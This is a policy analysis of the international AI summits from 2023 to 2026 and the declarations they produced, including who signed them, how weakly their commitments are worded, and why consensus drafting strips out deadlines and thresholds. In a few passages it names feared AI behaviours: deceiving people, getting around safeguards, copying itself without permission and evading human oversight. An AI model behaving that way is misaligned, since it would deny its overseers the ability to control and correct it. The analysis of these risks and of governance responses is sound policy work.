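# What international AI safety summits and declarations achieve and omit

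## The AI summits from 2023 to 2026

Governments have hosted a series of international summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023. Four have taken place, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi, and a fifth will follow in Geneva in June 2027. Heads of government and ministers attend, along with AI company executives, researchers, international organisations and civil society groups. Each summit has produced a declaration, a joint political text that governments endorse and that creates no legal duty. AI companies also signed their own voluntary pledges at Seoul and New Delhi.

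### A series without an organisation

The summits have no founding treaty, permanent secretariat, fixed membership or budget of their own. The host government chooses the title and themes, draws up the guest list and finds the money. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from the University of Oxford, called the result an "improvised sequence". They thought the looseness had helped at first, because governments could meet regularly without negotiating a formal framework. But it also meant that every summit depended on one government's ability to organise a complex event quickly and extract commitments from the guests, and they thought later hosts might know less about advanced AI than the early ones did. They proposed a small core staff that would stay on from one summit to the next, a steering group of the previous, current and next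 hosts, and choosing each host two years ahead.

The preparations for Geneva mostly follow the older pattern. In January 2026 the Swiss Federal Council offered to organise the next summit, leaving the final decision to the New Delhi summit a few weeks later (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The Swiss president announced the decision there. A Swiss ministry leads the work. The Council put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and ruled out any sponsor influence on the agenda or the political outcome (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, Switzerland prepared its offer with India, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Both suggest some of the continuity called for in the Oxford memo.

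The fifth summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That is sixteen months after the New Delhi summit. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) that the participants at Bletchley had wanted a summit every six months. Only Seoul kept to that interval, and each gap since has been longer than the one before.

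### The four summits and their signatories

| Date | Host | Title | Main outputs | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration; decision to commission a scientific report on advanced AI; plan for government-led testing of new models | 28 countries and the EU (November 2023); New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
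| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul and online) | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration, with a statement of intent on safety science; Seoul Ministerial Statement; companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Declaration: 10 countries and the EU (21 May 2024). Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU (22 May 2024) |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Paris Statement; a platform for public interest AI; over €109 billion of announced investment in France | 57 countries (11 February 2025); 58 in a later list, plus the EU and the African Union Commission |
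| 18–19 February 2026, within a longer programme that ended on 21 February | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration; companies' New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments; over $200 billion of expected investment in India | 88 countries and organisations (21 February 2026); 91 (24 February); 92 (31 May) |

Bletchley was the only one of the first three summits at which the United States, the United Kingdom and China all signed the main text. The list in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also includes India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia. New Zealand joined almost a year later. Countries can easily join late because a declaration doesn't need parliamentary ratification, so any count of signatories needs a date.

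China is missing from both political texts agreed at Seoul, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration at a leaders' session. China did not take part in that session because, CSIS reported, the organisers had invited it only to the ministers' meeting the next day. This does not explain why China is also missing from the Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed at the ministers' meeting. Brazil and Ireland, which were both at Bletchley, are missing from that statement too.

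The positions reversed in Paris, where China signed and the United States and the United Kingdom refused, for very different reasons. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all supported the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Paris list, but their absence drew far less comment. The published totals for Paris vary because the lists differ. The French president's office released the text on the last day of the summit as the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its list has 73 lines, but Estonia appears twice and some entries are organisations, such as the OECD, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. Without the repetition and the organisations, 57 countries remain. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that day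 that the French expected more to sign. The copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published lists Cambodia as a 58th country, followed by the EU and the African Union Commission. CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, gave 61 "countries and regional blocs", one more than the Canadian list.

The New Delhi declaration drew the most endorsements of any of the summits. On 21 February 2026 the Indian government announced 88, from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). On 23 February, *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (MLex, 2026) reported 89, citing an official statement. The total was 91 a day later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to the news agency report *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS,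 2026). By 31 May the list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) had 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. It omits Nigeria and Türkiye, which were at Bletchley, and South Africa and Thailand, which had signed in Paris.

The number of endorsers grew from 29 to 92, but the list changed considerably between declarations. Only the EU and eight countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) have endorsed all four main declarations. The United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries, have each endorsed three of the four.

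### From severe risks to investment

The British hosts focused the first summit on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A frontier model from 2023 may therefore be ordinary by 2026. Four of the five objectives in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) concerned the risks of such models and ways to reduce them. The participants singled out misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In the declaration, the governments acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The meeting was small, with about 150 representatives by the British count. The United Kingdom used it to launch its AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, and the United States announced its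 own.

The Seoul summit kept safety as a theme and added innovation and inclusivity. CSIS found some merit in the complaint that the extra themes diluted what had made the Bletchley summit distinctive, but it also saw real progress on safety. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own safety institutes, and the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration agreed that such institutes should work together as a network.

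The Paris summit broke more sharply with the earlier ones. The French hosts put "action" in the title, and President Emmanuel Macron presented AI chiefly as an opportunity. The programme covered investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had invited a much smaller group of countries with more advanced AI industries. CSIS judged that the larger gathering made agreement much harder to reach but suited the French aim of attracting capital. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

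India went further in the same direction. The trustworthiness of AI systems was one of its summit's seven themes, alongside others such as skills, energy efficiency, economic growth and wider access to computing power. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, a report for Fortune magazine, described an event that often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. An Indian minister expected over $200 billion of investment within two years, but the largest pledges Nolan listed run much longer: $110 billion over seven years from the conglomerate Reliance, and $100 billion by 2035 from the Adani Group. These pledges are the companies' own business plans, and governments promised no investment in the New Delhi Declaration.

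Over the series, hosts shifted the focus of their official texts and announcements from danger towards economic opportunity, but the early summits also dealt with development and the later ones with safety. At Bletchley, the United Kingdom and its partners announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa. The first International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that grew out of Bletchley, appeared a week before the Paris summit, and several side events in Paris dealt with loss of control. In New Delhi, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people were discussing such risks in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but complained that none of this reached the official outcome. The series had no permanent organisation behind it, so nobody was responsible for holding hosts to the original subject.

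### What a rule has to settle

Governments at a summit adopt a text by consensus, meaning that no signatory objects to any part of it. A government that dislikes a passage can press for its removal or decline to sign, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris. The resulting declarations are soft law, meaning non-binding rules, standards or pledges that may still change behaviour. Lawmakers can borrow from soft law, and companies can adjust their conduct to avoid embarrassment or get ahead of regulation. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from the early summits, according to Velasco and colleagues.

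How much a text can change behaviour depends partly on how specific it is. To apply any rule, people need answers to six questions: who acts, what they do, at what threshold, by when, who checks, and what follows a failure. For example, a city might require restaurant managers (who acts) to chill leftover cooked rice (what they do) to 5 °C or below (the threshold) within two hours of cooking (by when). A city inspector would read the temperature log on unannounced visits (who checks), and a kitchen that failed would have to close until it passed a second visit (what follows a failure).

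The rule needs each of these answers. Without the figure of 5 °C, the manager and the inspector can disagree in good faith about whether the rice is cold. With no inspector, the accuracy of the log depends on the honesty of the person who fills it in. If the city reduced the rule to "restaurants should handle food safely, as appropriate", every restaurant owner could sign it, even those whose refrigerators are too warm.

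A declaration does not have to answer all six questions itself. Governments can agree on a principle and leave the details to a parliament, a regulator or a standards body, and plenty of good law has started that way. But someone has to answer the questions eventually, because until then nobody can tell whether a government or company has kept its word.

Responsibility for preventing harm can be harder to assign for AI than for food served in a restaurant, where people know who the manager is. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or making purchases, with little human input. If an agent does damage along the way, the duty to prevent it might have belonged to the company that trained the underlying model, the firm that built a product on it, or the customer who set the goal.

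## What the four summit declarations commit governments to

The four summits produced five political texts, because leaders and ministers adopted separate texts in Seoul. None of the five creates a legal duty. When EU member states prepared to endorse the Paris Statement, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) listed it as "Approval of an NBI", a non-binding instrument. But people can still hold a government to a non-binding promise if its wording is clear enough.

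How much a sentence in a declaration commits its signatories to depends largely on its verb. In some sentences the signatories recognise something, such as a danger or another organisation's work. In others they express an intention, for example to cooperate more closely. In a few they promise an act that an outsider could check. A restaurant owner who recognises the importance of cold storage has promised nothing, and one who intends to improve it has promised very little. If she says she will install a new refrigerator by Friday, anyone can check whether she did.

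### Recognitions, intentions and promises

Most of the Bletchley Declaration records what governments "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "note". They also "encourage" AI developers to be open about how they handle dangerous capabilities. For their own future conduct they use "resolve", which appears four times in the UK government's copy. They resolve to work together, intensify their cooperation, support a network of scientific research and sustain a global dialogue. None of these commitments has an end point, so a government that sent delegates to a few meetings could say it had met nearly all of them. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, including once in the central passage on frontier risks, which the signatories will cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" upon. The only future date is in the last sentence, which looks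 forward to "meeting again in 2024", as they did in Seoul.

A smaller group discussed model testing at a separate session. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of that session, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies. Six months later in Seoul, leaders from the same ten countries and the EU adopted the text published as the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). It uses the verbs "recognize", "support", "strive" and "aim" to describe what they agreed. The most definite passage is in an annex, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), where the leaders declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. An outsider could check whether the network was created, but the leaders gave no date. They also listed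 steps they "may" take, including sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents.

The next day, ministers from a larger group adopted a longer text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It uses the words "we are committed" four times, always in the sections on innovation and inclusivity, for goals such as AI education and better access to AI resources for small firms. On safety, the ministers "recognize", "encourage", "plan" and "aim". They used firmer language for spreading AI than for controlling it, even though safety was still a main theme of the summit. However, the clearest task and deadline in any of the five texts are about safety. The ministers hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit.

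The Paris signatories wrote much of their statement in the past tense. They "have affirmed" six priorities and "have discussed" AI and energy, while some unnamed founding members "have launched" a platform for public interest AI. These claims can be checked, but they don't commit anyone to further action. In the clearest promise about the future, the participants "reaffirmed their commitment to initiate" two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel, according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief from South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, records that the UN General Assembly adopted terms of reference for both bodies six months later. Governments therefore kept this promise, but they had already made it at the UN, in the Global Digital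 Compact.

The New Delhi declaration typically uses an even weaker verb. The signatories "take note of" something six times in the text on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs. Taking note of an initiative means acknowledging that it exists, without joining, funding or even approving of it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in under a thousand words. The signatories "will work to foster shared understanding" and "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", but they set no dates.

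The shift in theme from safety to development did not make the promises easier to check, and they remained vague even on the hosts' favoured subjects. India wanted wider access to AI, and the declaration praises open-source software, but Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders' Declaration Means* found no concrete commitments on it.

### How the texts score on the six questions

The scores below measure how specifically each text describes what governments will do, regardless of how firm the verb is. "Yes" means an outsider could tell whether the signatories had done what they described. "Partly" means the text contains some of the answer but leaves room for honest disagreement.

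| Question | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration and annex | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris Statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Partly: signatories together | Partly: signatories and their safety institutes | Partly: signatories, with companies, civil society and academia | Partly: signatories, through the UN | Partly: signatories together |
| What they do | Partly: support research, meet again | Yes: form a network on safety science | Yes: develop proposals on risk thresholds | Yes: set up a UN dialogue and panel | No |
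| At what threshold | No | No | Partly: two dangerous capabilities, but no level | No | No |
| By when | Partly: 2024, for the next meeting only | No | Yes: before the Paris summit | Partly: follow-up at events in 2025 | No |
| Who checks | No | No | No | No | No |
| What follows a failure | No | No | No | No | No |

The threshold score for the Ministerial Statement was the hardest to settle. The ministers said a model could create severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. That is much more specific than anything in the other texts. But the ministers did not say how much help counts as meaningful or which test would measure it, so two governments could examine the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it had crossed the threshold.

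The Seoul texts also score "no" on who checks whether governments keep their commitments, though there is a case for giving them some credit. The ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models, but those evaluations would check companies' models, and nobody would check whether the ministers had promoted any. The leaders came a little closer in their annex, where they intend to "report progress", but they did not say to whom or how often.

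The "Who acts" score is the same throughout because the subject of nearly every sentence is "we". When 28 signatories say "we", no particular ministry has failed if nothing happens. This matters a great deal for tasks that somebody would have to volunteer for, but less for those with an obvious owner, such as hosting the next summit.

The two bottom rows contain only "no". *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Washington think tank Atlantic Council, criticised the New Delhi summit for lacking any means of accountability or enforcement. The same criticism applies to all four summits, including the first two, which people often remember as the serious ones.

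### What became of the shared risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated level of capability or risk above which developers must add safeguards or stop. On the first day of the Seoul summit, companies pledged to set their own thresholds. The governments' task was to work out a common threshold for severe risk that would apply to every developer. Without one, each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

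The ministers say they "plan to collaborate with the private sector, civil society and academia" to identify the thresholds at which risks would be severe without suitable safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the Paris summit. They did not commit to adopting any threshold.

The British co-hosts described this more boldly. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the same day, said countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, said that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". In the trade press, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* went further, with a headline about "red lines". Within a day or so, a plan to work on proposals was being described as a plan to draw limits. The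 outcome therefore looks like a larger failure when judged by the press release than when judged by the statement.

The words "threshold" and "frontier" do not appear in the Paris Statement, and "risks" appears only once, about the integrity of information. The signatories commend the earlier summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The refusal of the United States and the United Kingdom to sign cannot fully explain these omissions, because 21 of the 27 countries behind the Seoul plan signed in Paris, as did the EU. These signatories could have acknowledged in the statement that the planned work was late.

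Of those 27 countries, 25 were on the list at New Delhi, this time including the United States and the United Kingdom. The New Delhi declaration also contains no thresholds, and it does not use the words "risk", "safety" or "harm". One phrase seems to come from the Bletchley declaration. In 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In 2026, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

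Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist who chaired the Indian summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, thinks critics have misread the summit. In Singh and Ravindran's *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), a podcast interview, he said more than 60% of the events dealt with access, safety, cross-border cooperation and related matters. He also argued that existential risk was the wrong place to start in countries where AI could improve basic health care and schooling. That is a reasonable argument about emphasis, but his category is very broad, since it includes access, and conference sessions do not make up for a sentence missing from the text that governments endorsed.

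Strictly speaking, the ministers did not break a promise, because they had stated only a plan and an ambition. They had also not agreed to publish their proposals, so officials may have exchanged drafts in private. But neither later declaration contains a proposal, a new deadline or an explanation. The ministers had set a date without making anyone responsible for meeting it or for following up afterwards.

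### New Delhi's seven pillars

The New Delhi declaration is organised around seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called "chakras". Each pillar has at least one initiative attached.

| Pillar | Initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Promote affordable access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Help countries find and copy successful uses of AI |
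| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note on AI governance | Collect tests, benchmarks and good practice; list issues for national AI policies |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Connect research institutions and pool their abilities |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge and methods | Spread uses of AI that widen access to services and opportunities |
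| Human capital | Guiding principles for reskilling; playbook on workforce development | Advise on training and AI literacy |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles; playbook on resilient infrastructure | Advise on energy-efficient systems and the infrastructure behind them |

Governments had to join these initiatives separately from endorsing the declaration, and far fewer did. CPPR, a policy research centre in Kochi, India, counted 22 countries supporting the charter and 24 supporting the reskilling principles, compared with the roughly 90 that endorsed the declaration. Twenty-two countries and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, supported the Trusted AI Commons. The United States was not among them, although it endorsed the declaration, in which governments "recognize the development of" the commons. Nigeria supported the commons but is not on the declaration's list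 of endorsers.

The Trusted AI Commons comes closest to the safety work of the earlier summits. According to CPPR, its designers planned an open collection of tools for testing and auditing AI systems, chiefly for countries that can't afford to build their own. India would host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group would meet twice a year. A government buying an AI system for a public service could take a ready-made test for unfair treatment from the collection, but would have no duty to run it or act on a bad result.

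By June 2026, four months after the summit, the commons had not opened. Ravindran said that his colleagues had started gathering material and would announce it soon. But governments had not committed enough money to develop new tools, so at first the commons would only collect and display existing ones. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that already runs a catalogue of such tools, had agreed to help. The OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting Co-Chairs' Summary Statement* (2026) also lists contributing to the commons among the tasks of GPAI, a partnership of governments on AI that the OECD hosts.

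The Global AI Impact Commons was further along than the science network. Ravindran said the Commons already had several case studies and that its team was working with charitable funders, but he described the science network as a proposal whose future remained to be seen. The other initiatives are mainly documents. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the summit's outcomes page, offers the charter, the guidance note and the two sets of guiding principles. These were complete once published, and whether any ministry uses them is an open question.

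The Impact Commons is the only one of the seven pillars' platforms with public evidence of content, and that evidence dates from June. The Trusted AI Commons may have opened since. Money seems to have been a bigger obstacle than disagreement. Ravindran recalled no dispute with his Brazilian and Japanese co-chairs about the substance of their work, and he said companies had welcomed the idea. He hoped for a broader commitment of resources for Geneva. He acknowledged that almost none of the countries that endorsed the guidance note would have done so if it had been prescriptive.

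### Are such texts still useful?

Officials and diplomats can make a good case for declarations that contain few promises. A common text gives governments a shared vocabulary, so their specialists can at least discuss the same problem. It puts a danger on the official record, which makes it harder for a minister to dismiss it later as science fiction. It also gives civil servants a sentence their own government has endorsed, which they can cite when they ask for staff or money. The South Centre brief similarly argues that the New Delhi declaration set out developing countries' priorities in a form that negotiators can refine at the UN.

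The Seoul Ministerial Statement named dangers more specifically than the Bletchley Declaration. At Bletchley, governments had referred loosely to "issues of control". Six months later, ministers described a system that might deceive people, get around its safeguards or copy itself without permission. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia endorsed this description, alongside the United States and the United Kingdom. Later declarations omit such language, but the omission does not cancel the Seoul statement.

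The International AI Safety Report is a good test of the claim about mandates because its progress is easy to follow from summit to summit. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to support scientific research on frontier AI safety. The decision to commission the report came out of the same summit, but the declaration does not mention it. An interim version was ready for Seoul, where ministers resolved to support future reports and looked forward to the final version "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France". The final version appeared on 29 January 2025, twelve days before that summit opened.

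The ministers "plan" to work on risk thresholds but only "look forward" to the publication of the report, which had the same deadline. The wording on the report was weaker, yet the report arrived on time and the threshold proposals never appeared in public. By May 2024 the report already had writers and a published first version, whereas for thresholds governments had only listed the people they planned to consult. Thresholds were also more contentious, because a government that accepts one may have to act on it but can welcome a report without changing what it does.

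This supports a modest case for declarations. Ministers could lend the authority of 27 countries and the EU to a project that already existed, which probably helped the people running it. But similar wording produced nothing visible where no project existed.

In the Seoul annex, leaders affirmed their intention to use assessments like the report to "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The full report had just been published when the next declaration, the Paris Statement, was issued nine months later. The Paris Statement did not mention the report and called instead for a separate scientific panel at the UN.

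## Why consensus drafting removes operational content

Officials had finished the Paris Statement before any leader arrived. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, gave member states the final version on 4 February 2025, six days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union. By then, a government could realistically only sign the text or stay out. When a declaration lacks deadlines, thresholds or checks, officials have usually left them out or removed them weeks before the summit.

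### How a draft becomes a declaration

The host writes the first draft and so chooses the subjects. It can drop a subject by leaving it out, and a government that wants to add one has to persuade the host and then everyone else. The newsletter Transformer's *Leaked* reproduced a complete draft of the Paris Statement dated 30 January 2025. The draft already lacked the plan ministers had made in Seoul for shared risk thresholds. Transformer also reported that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction".

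The host then sends the draft to other governments for comment. EU delegations discussed versions of the Paris text on 14, 21 and 31 January and also commented in writing. Precise duties are the most likely to be weakened or removed at this stage, because officials look for words that could cost their government money or embarrass it. Few ministries would object to a promise to "cooperate on testing", but a promise to send test results to a named body every March raises questions about who pays, which secrets the results might reveal and what happens if the deadline is missed.

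In formal treaty talks, negotiators put square brackets around disputed words. They can remove the brackets by persuading the objector, softening the words or deleting them. If one state wants "[shall report every six months]" and another refuses, they might settle on "may share information, as appropriate". Numbers and named causes are easily lost this way. During the UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, the second draft mentioned neither fossil fuels nor a $120 billion target for adapting to climate change, according to Hindustan Times' *No mention of fossil fuels in COP31 draft* (2026). The drafts of the Paris and New Delhi texts that reached the public have no bracketed words, so outsiders cannot tell which government objected to what.

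A summit declaration has to be ready when the leaders meet, and deleting a disputed sentence is much faster than agreeing on a better one, which may take weeks. On 5 February 2025, EU member states received the finished Paris text with the instruction "Please answer YES or NO" and had until noon the next day, according to the Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). After two extensions, all of them had approved it by that evening. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) reproduces a note that Italy attached to its vote. In the note, Italy reserved its decision on joining the new platform for public interest AI, the most concrete project in the statement, because "there are not enough details about it available to date".

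Finally, each government decides whether to sign. Unlike in some weapons talks, one refusal does not block the text for everyone else, so the host has to weigh content against signatures. India delayed publishing the New Delhi declaration by a day to gather more signatures. "We are just trying to maximise the number," said its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. He had more than 70 endorsements and hoped for over 80, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026).

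### What changed between drafts

Almost nothing changed in the New Delhi declaration during its last nine days. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the version that EU delegations received on 10 February. Comparing it with the adopted text on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs turns up these differences:

| 10 February draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|
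| "participants from (number) countries" | "participants from countries" |
| "centered" | "centred" |
| "In complimentarily with" | "In complementarity with" |
| "we will work to fostering" | "we will work to foster" |
| No comma before "in order to" in the passage on science | Comma added |
| Endorsers listed as "A", "B" and "C" | Names of the endorsers |

Nobody added or removed a commitment. The spelling mistakes were still there on 13 February, when the Council secretariat sent out the text for the EU's endorsement. After the summit the list of endorsers grew, but the wording stayed the same.

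This comparison does not show that consensus drafting removed anything. The Council described the 10 February version as "revised", so governments may have bargained hard over earlier versions. India may also have written a text that nobody needed to weaken. Ravindran's remark that a prescriptive guidance note would have won almost no endorsements supports this second possibility, because a host who expects that has good reason to leave out prescriptions from the start.

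The Paris drafts contain clearer evidence of a cut. The news service MLex obtained an early, undated version in which governments committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary pledges from Bletchley and Seoul. *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) reports that in the final version governments merely "note" those pledges. The mention of the work of the network of AI safety institutes was also removed. The early commitment did not name anyone to do the monitoring, although no other passage in the known Paris drafts came as close to doing so. It would at least have given campaigners something to ask about a year later.

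The weaker sentence was already in the leaked draft of 30 January, so the cut came before then. A copy of the Élysée statement dated 7 February differs from that draft only in one sentence on governance and in a footnote limiting the statement to civilian uses of AI. The governance sentence changed from saying that governments took note of discussions in other forums to saying that they had "worked towards a mapping" of existing governance.

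### The least willing signatory

Jessica Galissaire, an expert familiar with diplomatic drafting, told Euronews (2025) that when many countries look for their smallest common denominator, the result is often "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". Arild Underdal, a Norwegian scholar who worked on fishing agreements in the North-East Atlantic, described this pattern in 1980 as the "law of the least ambitious program". Where states can act only by agreement, he argued, they will be "limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

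*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) sets out three assumptions that Underdal made: every state to which a decision applies must consent to it, states choose by comparing the consequences they expect, and each state cares only about its own gains and losses. Underdal accepted that arguments, payments or political pressure could sometimes move a reluctant state, but he thought the burden would usually fall on those who wanted a new rule.

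In an invented example, five states, A to E, are negotiating a rule for companies that develop frontier models. They rank possible rules from 0 (no rule) to 10 (very strict). At 1, developers share safety information "where appropriate". At 4, they must publish test results before releasing a model. At 9, an independent inspector must approve every release. The strictest rule each state would accept is 1 for A, 4 for B, 6 for C, 7 for D and 9 for E. Of the ten frontier developers, eight are in A, one is in C and one is in D.

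| States taking part | Strictest rule they all accept | Developers covered |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 1 | 10 |
| B, C, D, E | 4 | 2 |
| C, D, E | 6 | 2 |
| D, E | 7 | 1 |
| E | 9 | 0 |

If all five must agree, the rule is 1, even though four of them would accept 4 or more. Their limits average 5.4, but this doesn't affect the result. If the others go ahead without A, the rule rises to 4 but covers only two of the ten developers. Leaving out B as well raises the rule to 6 without reducing coverage further, because B has no developers.

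Underdal added in 1998 that only "pivotal" states have a real veto. In this example, A is pivotal and B is not. But a host that wants a long list of signatories will treat B's objections as seriously as A's, and will give up content to win a signature that adds nothing to coverage.

The other states could still pay A to accept more, or require A's developers to meet the stricter rule when selling in their markets. Hovi and Sprinz describe a case from the 1980s, when the United Kingdom was the least ambitious member in European talks on pollution from large power plants. The talks required unanimity, but other governments compensated the United Kingdom's allies until it was isolated, and it eventually made concessions. Such bargaining usually takes time and something valuable to offer, however, and EU delegations discussed the Paris drafts for only about three weeks.

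Consensus is also very common outside AI. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus accounted for 79% of decision rules in practice, but only 47% of the formal rules. Governments evidently often prefer to avoid a vote even where they could hold one. *Climate of Consensus* quotes a 2011 complaint by Mohamed Nasheed, then President of the Maldives, that two parties to the climate talks would agree, and then a third would object and reduce "the ambition of the others".

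### Why states choose shallow and soft agreements

Even a state that would accept a strict rule may not want one in a declaration. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that high compliance with treaties may just mean that the promises were easy, because states often write treaties that require very little of them. The paper measures the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. It accepts other scholars' observation that states usually keep their treaties, even with little enforcement, but disputes their conclusion that enforcement matters less than people think.

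In the five-state example, all five would probably comply with a rule of 1, since even A finds it acceptable. An official could truthfully report full compliance even though hardly any developer had changed its behaviour. The Paris promise of two UN bodies is largely similar, since it only repeated an earlier promise.

Downs and colleagues also argued that deeper agreements generally need stronger enforcement, because a state gains more by breaking them. Suppose C makes its developer delay a valuable product for three months of testing, while D quietly lets its own developer release a rival. C loses customers and has no remedy. If C expects this, it will prefer a vague text, even though it would have accepted a strict rule that bound D equally. Summit declarations have no enforcement, so their signatories have good reason to keep them shallow.

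Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal were more sympathetic to soft agreements in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They described law as "hard" when it is binding and precise and gives someone authority to interpret and apply it, and as softer when any of these features is weaker. States may choose softer law because it is quicker to negotiate, limits their independence less, lets them learn before they commit, and helps states with different interests compromise. All four reasons apply to AI, especially the chance to learn first, because the technology changes so quickly.

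A non-binding text can still be specific. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was not a treaty, but in it 35 states from both sides of the Cold War agreed by consensus to announce military manoeuvres in Europe of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance. Governments at the AI summits could have adopted an equally specific pledge without creating any legal duty. However, diplomats took about two years to negotiate the Helsinki text, and troops are easier to count than dangerous AI capabilities are to measure.

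### The two refusals in Paris

In the five-state example, the strict states will sign any weak text, but the British government said it had refused to sign one in Paris. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. The government said it agreed with much of the rest.

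The American objections were the opposite, though they are less well documented. According to CSIS, the United States reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental problems. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, mentions a report in the Times that the United States had wanted no reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The statement covered the last two but did not mention existential risk. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that Vice President JD Vance publicly attacked "excessive regulation" and ideological bias in AI, and singled out EU laws on privacy and online content. The Paris Statement would not have regulated anything, so his speech is better evidence of the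 general American attitude than of why the United States refused to sign.

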